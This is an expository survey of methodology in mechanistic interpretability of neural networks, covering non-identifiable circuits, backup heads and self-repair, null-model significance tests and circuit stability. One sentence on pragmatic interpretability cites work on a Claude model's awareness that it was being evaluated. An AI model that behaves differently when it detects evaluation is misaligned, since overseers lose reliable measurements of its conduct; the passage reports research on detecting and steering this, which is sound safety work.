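*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny network. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output therefore always equals X.

There are four possible circuits: {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty one. To test a circuit, we set every unit outside it to zero. The empty circuit always outputs 0, so it is wrong whenever X is 1. The other three always give the same output as the full network.

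Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied. Any other preference that treats the two units alike also leaves them tied, because swapping A and B does not change the network.

To decide between the circuits, we have to set A or B by hand and compare the network's output with each circuit's prediction. A circuit predicts no change if the unit we set is outside it. The table shows the cases where the predictions differ.

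| Input X | Intervention | Network's output | {A} predicts | {B} predicts | {A, B} predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | set B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only {A, B} is right every time. The preference for small circuits had ruled out the one complete description of the network.

Setting A to 1 when X is 0 is an interchange intervention, because it gives A the value it would have if X were 1. Ablation can also decide between the explanations if researchers require that removing the circuit destroys the behaviour. Removing A or B alone doesn't change the output, but removing both leaves it stuck at 0.

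Adding questions like these can only reduce the number of perfect explanations. We knew which units to set here, but finding the interventions that distinguish between candidate explanations in a large network is an unsolved problem. Some interventions also give misleading results, as the dispute over swaps along dormant directions showed.

### Searches that keep half a mechanism

Conmy and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they tested their search methods on a toy transformer with an OR gate. The gate consisted of two attention heads that both output 1, followed by an MLP that computed 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) from their outputs x and y, which is 0 when both inputs are 0 and 1 when at least one is 1.

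ACDC, the edge-by-edge search, first tries removing one head's edge. The output stays at 1 because the other head is still active, so the search removes that edge permanently. Removing the other head's edge would now change the output to 0, so the search keeps it. The resulting circuit is faithful but contains only one of the gate's two inputs, and the order of testing determines which one.

Subnetwork probing also found only one of the heads, along with several unnecessary parts. Head importance scoring found neither head, because it relies on gradients, and when both inputs are 1, a small change in either input doesn't affect the output.

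*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) argues that OR gates cause circuit searches to miss key mechanisms and to return different circuits on different runs. It proposes testing edges in two directions. The first starts from a normal run of the model and corrupts a single input, and the second starts from a corrupted run and restores a single input. In an OR gate, either input is enough to produce the output, so corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring either one brings the output back. The second test therefore reveals both inputs. An AND gate needs both inputs, so only the first test reveals them.

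This also limits how much repeating a search can help. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that appear in most of the repeated runs, which removes a lot of noise. But if half the runs return {A} and half return {B}, neither A nor B appears in most runs, so the rule would remove the whole mechanism. Combining the results of all the runs would recover it, but would also keep the noise.

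### Backup heads

Something similar happens in GPT-2 Small during indirect object identification (IOI). Three attention heads, called name movers, help copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three changes the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

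Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how removing one whole attention layer causes another to increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair in many later attention heads in several models, though it usually left a small, noticeable change in the output.

Unit B in the two-pathway network always carries the signal, whereas a backup head may do nothing until another head fails. Gong and colleagues prove that such a backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head if researchers only measure heads one at a time in the intact model. They therefore measure the effect of removing each head with and without the name movers present, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are removed.

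This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues repeated it after removing other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is damaged. The comparison with other methods is somewhat unfair, because researchers had originally identified the backups by removing the name movers. But when Gong and colleagues held the selected heads at their normal outputs while the name movers were missing, performance dropped sharply, which is more direct evidence that these heads do the repair.

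*The Hydra Effect* raises the question of whether the responsible component is the one that acts in the intact network or the one that compensates after its removal. The answer depends on what we want to explain. The name movers help explain how the intact model predicts a name, and the backups explain why it can still do so after the name movers are removed, so both explanations can be right.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on. They vary the strength λ of the main component's signal. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer distinguishes between two opposite prompts, and at −1 it is reversed. They find that another component's contribution to the right answer is roughly

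own + γλ,

where "own" and γ are constants for that component. A component that switched on would contribute a constant amount until the main signal became weak enough, then suddenly contribute more. Instead, the contributions changed along a nearly straight line.

Suppose a head has own = 1 and γ = −1. In the intact model, the head looks dormant because a contribution of −1, which opposes the main signal, cancels its own contribution of 1. Removing the main signal also removes the opposing part, so the head then contributes 1. A real backup that switches on could give the same measurements at λ = 1 and λ = 0, which is why the intermediate values matter.

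In four language models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 components followed such a line, and 52 of those opposed the main signal. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed it, and all seven opposed the signal. The other three may work differently, and most of the evidence comes from a single task. But if Ahmad and colleagues are right about the seven heads, those heads are part of the model's normal mechanism, so a circuit without them is incomplete and they do not form a rival circuit.

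### When different circuits mean different mechanisms

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about what it means when circuits differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that their 75 circuits for copying rare or common words carry out the same computation. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* concluded that a task can involve several mechanisms, because a circuit for one variant of the task often fails on another variant.

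The small transformers trained on two rules show what results the first study's tests give when the mechanisms really differ. The next table compares them with the Pythia language models. The last row shows how much the edges found in only one condition help in other conditions, as a percentage of how much they help in their own.

| | Rare and common words, Pythia | Two rules, small transformers |
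|---|---|---|
| Overlap between repeated searches in one condition | 0.385–0.795 | 0.789 |
| Overlap between conditions | 0.366–0.763 | 0.211 |
| Help in other conditions | 81–97% | −6% |

In each Pythia model, changing the kind of words lowered the overlap by at most 0.032 compared with repeating the search. With the two rules, the overlap fell by more than half, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

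Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between sequences of different words. In the four larger models, at least 94% of swaps produced the other sequence's answer, and swaps between rare and common words worked as well as swaps between two rare or two common words. However, these figures come from the layer where swaps worked best, which was the last layer in two of those models and a late one in the others. By then, the activation may already contain the answer, and two different mechanisms could have produced it in the same form. The evidence in the table is more convincing because it concerns the edges that produce the answer.

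*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared 136 pairs of task variants. In entity binding, for example, the model reads which object is in which box and must name the object in a given box. The answer is the first object listed in one variant, the second in another, and so on. For each pair, the researchers tested each variant's circuit on the other variant.

| Task | Both circuits work on the other variant | Only one does | Neither does |
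|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Sequence completion is the task most like the copying task of Bayat Makou and colleagues, and every circuit found for it worked on the other variants. The two studies' results therefore agree on the kind of task they share. The failures occur in tasks that Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test.

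The 86 pairs where only one circuit works are weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because the circuit for the harder problem may include everything the easier one needs. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two didn't work for adding three. The copying task was also uneven in the largest Pythia model, where circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, while circuits for more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

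The seven pairs where neither circuit works are much stronger evidence. The researchers also grouped the sentences by which edges mattered for each one, without using the variant labels, and in all seven cases this mostly separated the two variants. They then searched for a circuit in each group, and in four cases the circuits clearly specialised in different variants. Randomly chosen groups also led to some specialisation in two cases, so this evidence is not decisive for every pair.

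Overlap alone would have been a poor guide to whether two circuits worked on each other's variants, since the median overlap was 0.45 for pairs where neither did and 0.54 for pairs where both did. Finding a single faithful circuit also doesn't show that there is a single mechanism. When the researchers mixed addition and entity binding in one dataset, the search on Llama found a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, where 1 means matching the full model. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. Most of the mixed circuit's edges were in one or both of the separate circuits, so it was largely a combination of the two.

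A structural difference between two circuits is good evidence that they use different mechanisms if it is larger than the differences among circuits found by repeating the same search, and if each circuit fails on the other's inputs. The best confirmation is a pair of ablations, one that damages the first ability and spares the second, and one that does the reverse, as in the small transformers.

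Circuits can also differ because researchers made different choices in their analysis. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven such choices and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, unlike those for rare and common words. Having many circuits for a task is not always harmless, so researchers have to check each case.

### What should an explanation achieve?

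Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends partly on what explanations are for. On a realist view, a network carries out a particular algorithm, and the researcher's job is to find it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. They require explanations to be causal and falsifiable, and to describe what is actually in the model.

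Having many faithful circuits does not refute this view. The two-pathway network has a true description, which is that A and B both copy the input and either is enough, but a small faithful circuit need not be that description. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the similar point that a realist needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm, so identifiability is a precondition for realist claims.

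Other researchers would choose among the remaining candidates by simplicity and other explanatory virtues. Scientists often do this, and it is a reasonable way to reject explanations with needless detail. But simplicity cannot choose between {A} and {B}, and using it too early rules out {A, B}. It is safer to compare explanations on a wide range of interventions first, then use simplicity only to choose among those that predict the results equally well. Networks need not be economical, and backup heads suggest that trained models often are not.

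Pragmatists judge an explanation by what it helps people do. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how a team at Google DeepMind gave up on full reverse-engineering of models and now measures its progress on tasks chosen to stand in for specific safety goals. Nanda points to work at Anthropic on a Claude model's awareness that it was being evaluated, where simply steering the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

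This attitude resembles constructive empiricism, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory should predict what we can observe and need not describe hidden reality. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies it to sparse autoencoders. On this view, researchers can use a feature to predict and control a model without claiming that it is one of the model's own concepts.

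For a pragmatist, some ambiguities are harmless. Someone who only wants to predict the two-pathway network's output can use {A}, {B} or {A, B}. But someone who wants to disable the behaviour and trusts {A} will remove A and find that the behaviour continues. That person needs the same information that a realist wants. Usefulness should also be measured against a baseline, since a method can do well on a practical task without using anything the model learned.

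Some researchers object to judging all interpretability work by its immediate usefulness. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post that sets out the new approach, argues that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. This is a good argument for allowing exploratory research, but it does not make an untested explanation more likely to be true.

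The remaining option is to report every explanation that fits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this when the evidence cannot decide between them. It asks researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, which explanations they consider and how they measure errors. Researchers can choose these to suit their purpose, but once they have, which explanations fit best is a matter of fact. If several fit equally well, presenting one of them as the result is misleading. *Position* (2026), which concerns scientific models in general, likewise argues that claims about mechanisms should depend on tests that could tell the alternatives apart. It also accepts that partial evidence can help by ruling out some explanations and justifying provisional action.

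Reporting the whole set is honest, but a list of 910,000 interpretations of a logic gate isn't very useful. A better report would describe what the explanations have in common, where they differ and which experiment would separate them. For the two-pathway network, before anyone has set A or B by hand, the report could be as short as "Either A or B alone is enough, and setting each unit in turn would show whether the network uses both."

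## How is a finding tested against a null model?

A researcher who has found a faithful circuit still has to show that the same method would rarely do as well on a network without the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test for this that suits any method with a numerical score:

1. Choose a score for how well an explanation fits a network, such as a probe's accuracy on new sentences or a circuit's faithfulness.
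2. Build B null networks, for example by redrawing the trained network's weights B times.
3. Run the whole method on each null network, including any search, and score each resulting explanation on the network it came from.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

Suppose a search finds a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 in a trained network. The researcher repeats the search on 99 null networks, and in three of them it finds a circuit that scores 0.92 or more. Then p = (1 + 3) / (99 + 1) = 0.04.

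The trained network ranks fourth out of 100 here. If training made no difference to the score, every rank would be equally likely, so the network would have a 4% chance of ranking fourth or higher. The added 1 counts the trained network as one of the 100.

Many researchers leave out the added 1 when they compute a p-value. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this produces too many false alarms. With 20 null networks and a threshold of 0.05, a researcher who leaves it out would accept a result that one null network matched, because 1/20 = 0.05. Yet a network would rank first or second out of 21 by luck alone in 9.5% of cases. The error matters most when there are many tests. In their example from genetics, a laboratory tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 genes get a p-value of exactly zero,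 and no correction for multiple tests can remove a zero. A researcher who tests every feature of a large sparse autoencoder has the same problem.

With B null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100. Twenty are therefore just enough for the usual 5% threshold, provided the trained network beats them all.

### The size of the gap

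A p-value of 0.04 is compatible with very different findings. The 99 null circuits might have an average faithfulness of 0.90, in which case the search does almost as well when the network is untrained. Or they might average 0.30, with three that match or beat the real circuit by chance. Researchers should therefore also report the gap between the real score and the typical null score.

They also need to know how precise the scores are. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* estimates how much a circuit's faithfulness can vary when only the sample of 200 test prompts changes. The median was 5.6 percentage points, so a gap of 0.02 could easily disappear with other prompts. The p-value varies too. Another set of 99 null networks might contain one circuit that scores 0.92, which would give a p-value of 0.02, or six, which would give 0.07.

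*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives examples of this procedure only for probes. Applied to circuits, it would score each one against the null network's own outputs, and so would give the false-alarm rate that Conmy and colleagues could not get from their reset networks.

### Common mistakes

Many circuit studies compare a discovered circuit with random sets of edges. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), the discovered circuits were more faithful than random edges by 86 to 94 percentage points in four models. All 75 circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found for copying beat each of 100 random edge sets of the same size. Such large gaps show that the chosen edges matter more than most. But the researchers searched for circuits with high scores and drew the random ones without any search. If a researcher draws 1,000 random circuits, keeps the best and compares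 it with 100 new random circuits, that circuit has a 91% chance of beating all 100, even if every difference between circuits is due to luck.

The remedy is to repeat the search under the null hypothesis. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this with a "selection-matched null", which treats the labels within each pair of examples as interchangeable and repeats the entire selection procedure to see how high the score gets. The paper notes that even a significant result does not establish that the selected parts are the smallest possible set or the only one.

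Choosing and scoring an explanation on the same data inflates its score. If 1,000 masks each produce random answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, the best one will get about 66 right, but it will get only about 50 of the next 100 right. Choosing and scoring the null networks' explanations this way inflates their scores too, so the p-value remains valid. But the faithfulness score is still too high, and the inflated null scores may hide a real difference.

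The salmon study exposed the mistake of testing many layers or features without a correction. At a threshold of 5%, 20 independent tests have a more than 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm, according to *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025). The Bonferroni correction for 12 layers lowers the threshold to 0.0042, which no result can reach with fewer than 239 null networks. Researchers can use fewer null networks if they record the best layer's score in every network, trained or null, and compare those scores. This accounts for the choice of layer and needs only one test.

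When researchers test thousands of features, they may accept some false alarms and instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) does this with knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that have similar statistics but no connection of their own to the labels. A feature counts as a discovery only if it outperforms its copy by a large enough margin. This limits the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions, so any one list may contain a larger share. The paper's example of reporting that at most 10% of 129 discoveries are false is therefore worded too strongly.

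A high p-value does not prove that a mechanism is absent. If the null scores follow a bell curve and training raises a network's expected score by one standard deviation, the test would miss this improvement about three times out of four, and adding more null networks would barely help. To argue that training made no important difference, researchers should decide in advance the largest gap they would ignore, then show that their data rule out anything larger.

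### Six circuits and five tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applies such tests to circuits most thoroughly. Its tests compare a circuit with the full model, or with random circuits in the same trained model, without randomising the networks.

They tested six circuits that other researchers had already described. Two came from small transformers that a compiler had built from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. The other four came from trained models:

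- induction, in a two-layer transformer;
- docstring, in a four-layer transformer that predicts the next variable name in a program's documentation;
- indirect object identification (IOI), in GPT-2 Small;
- greater-than, also in GPT-2 Small, which completes a range of years with a later year.

A circuit passes the first three tests in the table if the data do not contradict the null hypothesis, and it passes the last two if they do.

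| Test | Null hypothesis | Circuits from trained models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40 to 60% of inputs | None |
| Independence | Without the circuit, the rest of the model has scores unrelated to the full model's | Induction |
| Minimality | Removing any edge of the circuit matters more than removing an irrelevant edge, at least 90% of the time | Induction; docstring in one of two accounts |
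| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | All four |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time | Induction, IOI and greater-than; docstring only against random circuits from outside it |

Both compiled circuits passed the first three tests, as they should.

In the equivalence test, the circuits outscored the full model on only 3% (induction), 7% (greater-than), 10% (docstring) and 24% (IOI) of inputs. The test doesn't measure the size of the differences, so a circuit that always scored very slightly below the model would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the rest would pass.

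For the minimality test, Shi and colleagues measured how much an irrelevant edge matters by adding a random path to the circuit, removing one of the new edges and recording the change. They repeated this 1,000 or 10,000 times, then compared each real edge with the results, using a Bonferroni correction. The greater-than circuit could lose about half its edges and the IOI circuit about a fifth with little effect on faithfulness. Shi and colleagues count the docstring circuit as minimal in their main results but not in their appendix, where they report that fewer than half its edges stood out from the irrelevant ones.

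The sufficiency test compared each circuit with 100 random circuits made of complete paths from input to output. To pass, a circuit had to be more faithful than at least 96 of them. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the other two passed against random circuits with 30%. These comparisons are less demanding than they sound, because a random circuit that keeps each edge with a probability of 90% has only about three chances in 100,000 of containing every edge of a particular 100-edge circuit. The random circuits were also not found by a search, so the test shows that the published circuits are unusual in their model, but not how often the same search would succeed in a network without the mechanism.

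In the partial necessity test, Shi and colleagues unexpectedly found that removing only the circuit hurt performance on the IOI and greater-than tasks more than removing the entire model, when they replaced activations with those from a similar sentence. This did not happen when they replaced activations with zeros. They conclude that a circuit cannot be judged only by the damage from removing it.

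The independence test shows why it is risky to treat a high p-value as a success. The measured dependence was 0.001 for induction, IOI and docstring, but induction passed with a p-value of 0.669 while the other two failed with 0.01. Induction may have passed because its data, just 40 text sequences, was too limited to detect a dependence. Greater-than failed although its measured dependence rounds to zero. Its p-value can appear as 0.000 because the formula leaves out the added 1. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these tests miss a real difference.

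### Stability and guarantees

Later work has concentrated on whether a circuit search finds the same circuit when repeated. Méloux and colleagues resampled their sentences 100 times and repeated a gradient-based search each time. Across three tasks and three language models, the circuits overlapped by an average of 0.561. Paraphrasing the prompts changed them less (average overlap 0.799). Changing the search settings could change them far more. In a small Llama model, the IOI circuit from one set of settings overlapped by only 0.071 with a typical circuit from the others.

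Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds a tentative threshold of 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Some of the instability may come from poor circuits. The IOI circuits in that Llama model had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on 69 to 82% of the sentences. Variation among circuits that fail to explain the behaviour is weak evidence of whether faithful circuits vary as much.

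Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn resampling into a guarantee. They delete each example from the dataset with probability d, run the search, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep only the parts that the search selects in more than a share τ of the runs. With 99.9% confidence, those parts would remain in the circuit after any r changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example and

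r = log(1.5 − τ) / log d, rounded down.

Their main image experiments used τ = 0.95 and d = 0.6, so the guarantee covers a single change. With the same τ, deleting 99% of the examples each time would extend the guarantee to 59 changes, but the search would need a much larger dataset to work.

The certified circuits were also smaller. On IOI, they kept 13% of GPT-2 Small's edges instead of 30%, and both versions got every answer right. For image classes, Anani and colleagues report that the circuits were much more accurate than the full network, such as 94% against 7% on one set of difficult photographs. But they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit could get a perfect score by always answering "crocodile". These accuracies are therefore not evidence that the circuits are faithful.

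*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* offers a different guarantee, that a circuit's output stays close to the network's for every input in a small region, not just the sampled ones. On four image tasks, circuits from an ordinary search met this standard in only 9.5 to 46.5% of cases. A search that used proof software met it every time, with circuits of similar size. However, it took about 50 minutes on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary search took a fraction of a second, and it currently works only for small networks.

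A stable or certified circuit should still be compared with circuits from null networks, because it can be a false positive. An edge detector returns the same picture for an image every time, even though it doesn't use the network being explained. Similarly, a randomised network may contain circuits that meet the same certification criteria.

### Questions, explanations and errors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* places the test within a broader framework, where an explanation is a simpler model that should answer certain questions about the network. Researchers choose how much weight each question gets. Existing methods fix the questions, the allowed explanations and the error measure, usually implicitly.

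| Method | Questions | Admissible explanations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Which label goes with these activations? | Linear classifiers | Wrong labels |
| Circuit search | What does the network output for these inputs? | Subnetworks | Distance between predicted probabilities |
| Interchange intervention | What does it output after this swap? | Ways to match an algorithm's variables to parts of the network | Wrong predictions |

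The total error of an explanation e is

L(e) = weighted average over all questions of D(the network's answer, e's answer),

where D is the error measure. The best explanation has the lowest L, and it is identifiable if no other explanation does equally well, apart from differences that the researchers have agreed to ignore. The framework distinguishes four kinds of failure:

| Failure | Example | Remedy |
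|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A circuit changes when researchers resample the sentences | More data, resampling, corrections for multiple tests |
| Misspecification | Researchers allow only linear maps, but a layer stores the variable nonlinearly | Report the lowest error reached, and consider other kinds of explanation |
| Non-identifiability | Either of two pathways is enough to produce the output | Ask more questions, or report every explanation that fits |
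| Mismatch between measurement and claim | Researchers treat a sentiment probe's accuracy as evidence that BERT's layers compute sentiment | Compare with a suitable null model |

A low p-value does not show that an explanation is complete or unique. A circuit might beat all 100 null networks while accounting for only 40% of a behaviour, and many other circuits might do equally well.

Researchers can still choose questions and admissible explanations that favour the answer they want. The framework only requires them to disclose those choices, so readers can see, for example, that a circuit was the best of only a few candidates.

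### Objections

Even an improved method needs a comparison with null networks to show that it produces fewer false alarms than the old one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also argues that many improvements so far, such as limiting a probe's capacity or adding random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies.

Another objection is that exploratory work should not have to meet such standards. The paper does exempt work that aims only to generate hypotheses. The exemption should end when someone presents the hypothesis as a finding, which then needs to be tested on data that was not used to form it.

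Researchers who judge explanations by their usefulness also need a baseline. For example, if adding a feature's direction to a model's activations makes the model more polite, they should check whether adding random directions of the same size does too.

The objection about the computation required is partly right. The paper notes that the test requires no retraining of the model, that some null models take a single run or less to build, and that 20 of them can be enough. The test therefore takes little computation for probes, but for a circuit search or a sparse autoencoder, 20 null networks mean 20 more complete searches or training runs. Anani and colleagues could repeat their search 1,000 times with about 2.4 times the computation of one run because they reused calculations from the same network, which can't be done across null networks with different weights.

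## Which null model suits which claim?

Researchers have to match the null model to their claim. A low p-value shows only that a finding scored higher than the null models did, so its meaning depends on what those null models lacked. If a circuit beats random sets of edges in a trained model, the same search could still find it in an untrained model. A probe that does better on a trained network than on an untrained one may have found information that the trained network never uses.

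| Claim | Null model | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training produced this | The same network with random weights | Everything the network learned | Architecture and inputs |
| Training the inner layers produced this | Random layers with trained embeddings | What the layers learned | Architecture, and what the embeddings record about each token |
| Later training produced this | An early checkpoint of the same model | What the model learned afterwards | Architecture, starting weights and early learning |
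| These parts matter | Random parts of the same model, equal in number and type | The choice of parts | The trained model and the amount of it removed |
| These parts matter for this task in particular | Circuits for other tasks | The link between circuit and task | The search method, and any parts that every task needs |
| These parts carry this content | Activations from other prompts | Information about the current prompt | Normal activation values |
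| The method finds real mechanisms | A network with a planted, known circuit | Other routes to the output | One known mechanism |

The planted circuit contains the mechanism being claimed, so it is not strictly a null model. It measures how often a method finds the mechanism when it is present, while the others measure how often the method appears to find it when it is absent.

### Random weights and early checkpoints

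To show that training produced a finding, researchers repeat the analysis on randomised networks. If these networks keep parts of the trained network, such as its embeddings, its weight sizes or some of its layers, the comparison supports only a claim about what the rest of the training adds.

An early checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. It started from the same weights as the finished model and contains whatever the model had learned by then, so it suits claims about a particular ability that appears late. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* followed circuits through the checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. Within a task, the circuits for different prompts overlapped most during the first 32 billion tokens of training, but the model's accuracy was around chance for most of its training. Strong overlap between circuits is therefore not evidence that a model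 has learned the task, although someone who had only the finished model might mistake it for evidence.

### Parts that matter, and parts that matter for one task

Removing any large group of components will damage a model. To show that particular components matter, researchers have to remove a random group of the same size and compare the damage. The groups should also match in type, because an attention head and a whole MLP block perform very different amounts of computation. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, MLP blocks make up 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit, so an unmatched random group would consist almost entirely of attention heads. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library with thirteen circuit-discovery algorithms, includes matched baselines.

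*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* made this comparison for six tasks on five language models, then added a second one. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (IOI), a multiple-choice question about colours, and easy and hard science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers scored every component and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit was the set of components kept for at least half of the prompts. The researchers did the same with individual MLP neurons.

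The two scoring methods were EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG multiplies the difference between a component's activations on two contrasting prompts by the gradient of the model's score for the right answer, averaged over several points between the prompts. RelP uses the same product but calculates the gradient differently, for example by treating attention patterns as constants.

The first comparison gives the extra damage, which is the accuracy left after removing a random group minus the accuracy left after removing the circuit, as a share of the original accuracy. The second gives the specificity gap, which is

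accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is removed − average accuracy lost on it when another task's circuit is removed.

| Circuit made of | Scoring method | Typical share of a prompt's circuit found in the task's circuit | Extra damage over random group | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 points |
| Whole components | RelP | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 points |
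| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 points |

Removing circuits made of whole components did more damage than removing random groups of components, but with EAP-IG, removing an unrelated task's circuit did about as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits, by contrast, were specific to their tasks, but very few of the neurons that mattered for one prompt also mattered for most others. These differences remained when the researchers replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

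The random groups for the EAP-IG component circuits cannot have matched them fully, though. The control was supposed to contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit, all from outside it. But Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and its addition circuit uses about 24, which leaves about two for the control. The addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B uses all 28. The sizes and compositions that the paper reports imply that every one of these circuits contains more than half of its model's MLP blocks, so none of them could be matched exactly. Some of the 56% may come from losing more MLP blocks. The neuron circuits do not have this problem, because each contains at most a few thousand of more than 200,000 neurons.

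The large number of MLP blocks also helps explain the small specificity gap, because a model without most of its MLP blocks will probably fail at everything. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of those heads mostly attended to the start of the text, whatever the task.

Shared components may still be important when the gap is small. Two tasks may share components because the model solves both with the same algorithm. Earlier researchers drew that conclusion about IOI and a task involving coloured objects, whose circuits in GPT-2 Medium had 78% of their attention heads in common. But a common algorithm is an unlikely explanation if addition and science questions share components to a similar degree. Comparing a circuit with circuits for unrelated tasks is therefore more informative than comparing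 it with circuits for similar tasks.

The researchers also tried removing only the components in one task's circuit that were missing from another's. For addition, this eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so addition does seem to have components of its own. For each of the other tasks, removing these components lowered accuracy on different tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

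IOI was an exception among the neuron circuits, because removing its circuit did not change IOI accuracy. An experiment with sparse autoencoder features on Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Removing the 256 features shared by most IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own most important features made the right name far less likely. The shared features probably represent the sentence pattern, while the features that pick out a name differ from prompt to prompt. If so, a single circuit for the whole task would miss the name-specific features, which researchers most want to explain.

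The two scoring methods also differed on which parts matter. For the same model and task, their component circuits overlapped by 0.23 on average and their neuron circuits by 0.16. Two random tenths of a model's components would overlap by about 0.05, so the methods agree more than they would by chance. But the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. If two methods find quite different circuits that both beat a random group, beating a random group is weak support for either circuit in particular.

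Some researchers now routinely combine the two comparisons. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons and autoencoder features that are more active in stories than in other text. They removed these parts and compared the effect with the average effect of removing ten random sets of the same size. They also tested the model on elementary science questions, which the removal should not affect. Removing the selected parts impaired story completion more than removing random ones did, without comparable harm to performance on the science questions.

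Their random features are a weak comparison because most features in an autoencoder are inactive on most text, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* avoided this problem by drawing its random features only from those with a nonzero score on at least one prompt. In the story experiment, the science questions are a better comparison because they test the same features on another task.

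### Parts that carry content

Parts of a network that matter greatly for a task may still contain no information about the particular question. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports such a case in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The model answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between options A and B. The experimenter selected 12 neurons based on how setting them to zero affected the margin between the right letter and the wrong one.

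These neurons passed several common checks:

- Setting all 12 to zero cut the margin by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons from the same layers had no effect.
- The effect of any subset was almost exactly the sum of its neurons' separate effects.
- The subsets that mattered most for one wording of a question also mattered most for other wordings.
- On ten new questions, the same neurons cut the margin by 24%.

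The experimenter then gave the neurons the values they took on other questions. The margin changed by 1% or less, even when the right answer to the other question was the opposite letter. The neurons therefore did not seem to carry information about the city or even about which letter to choose.

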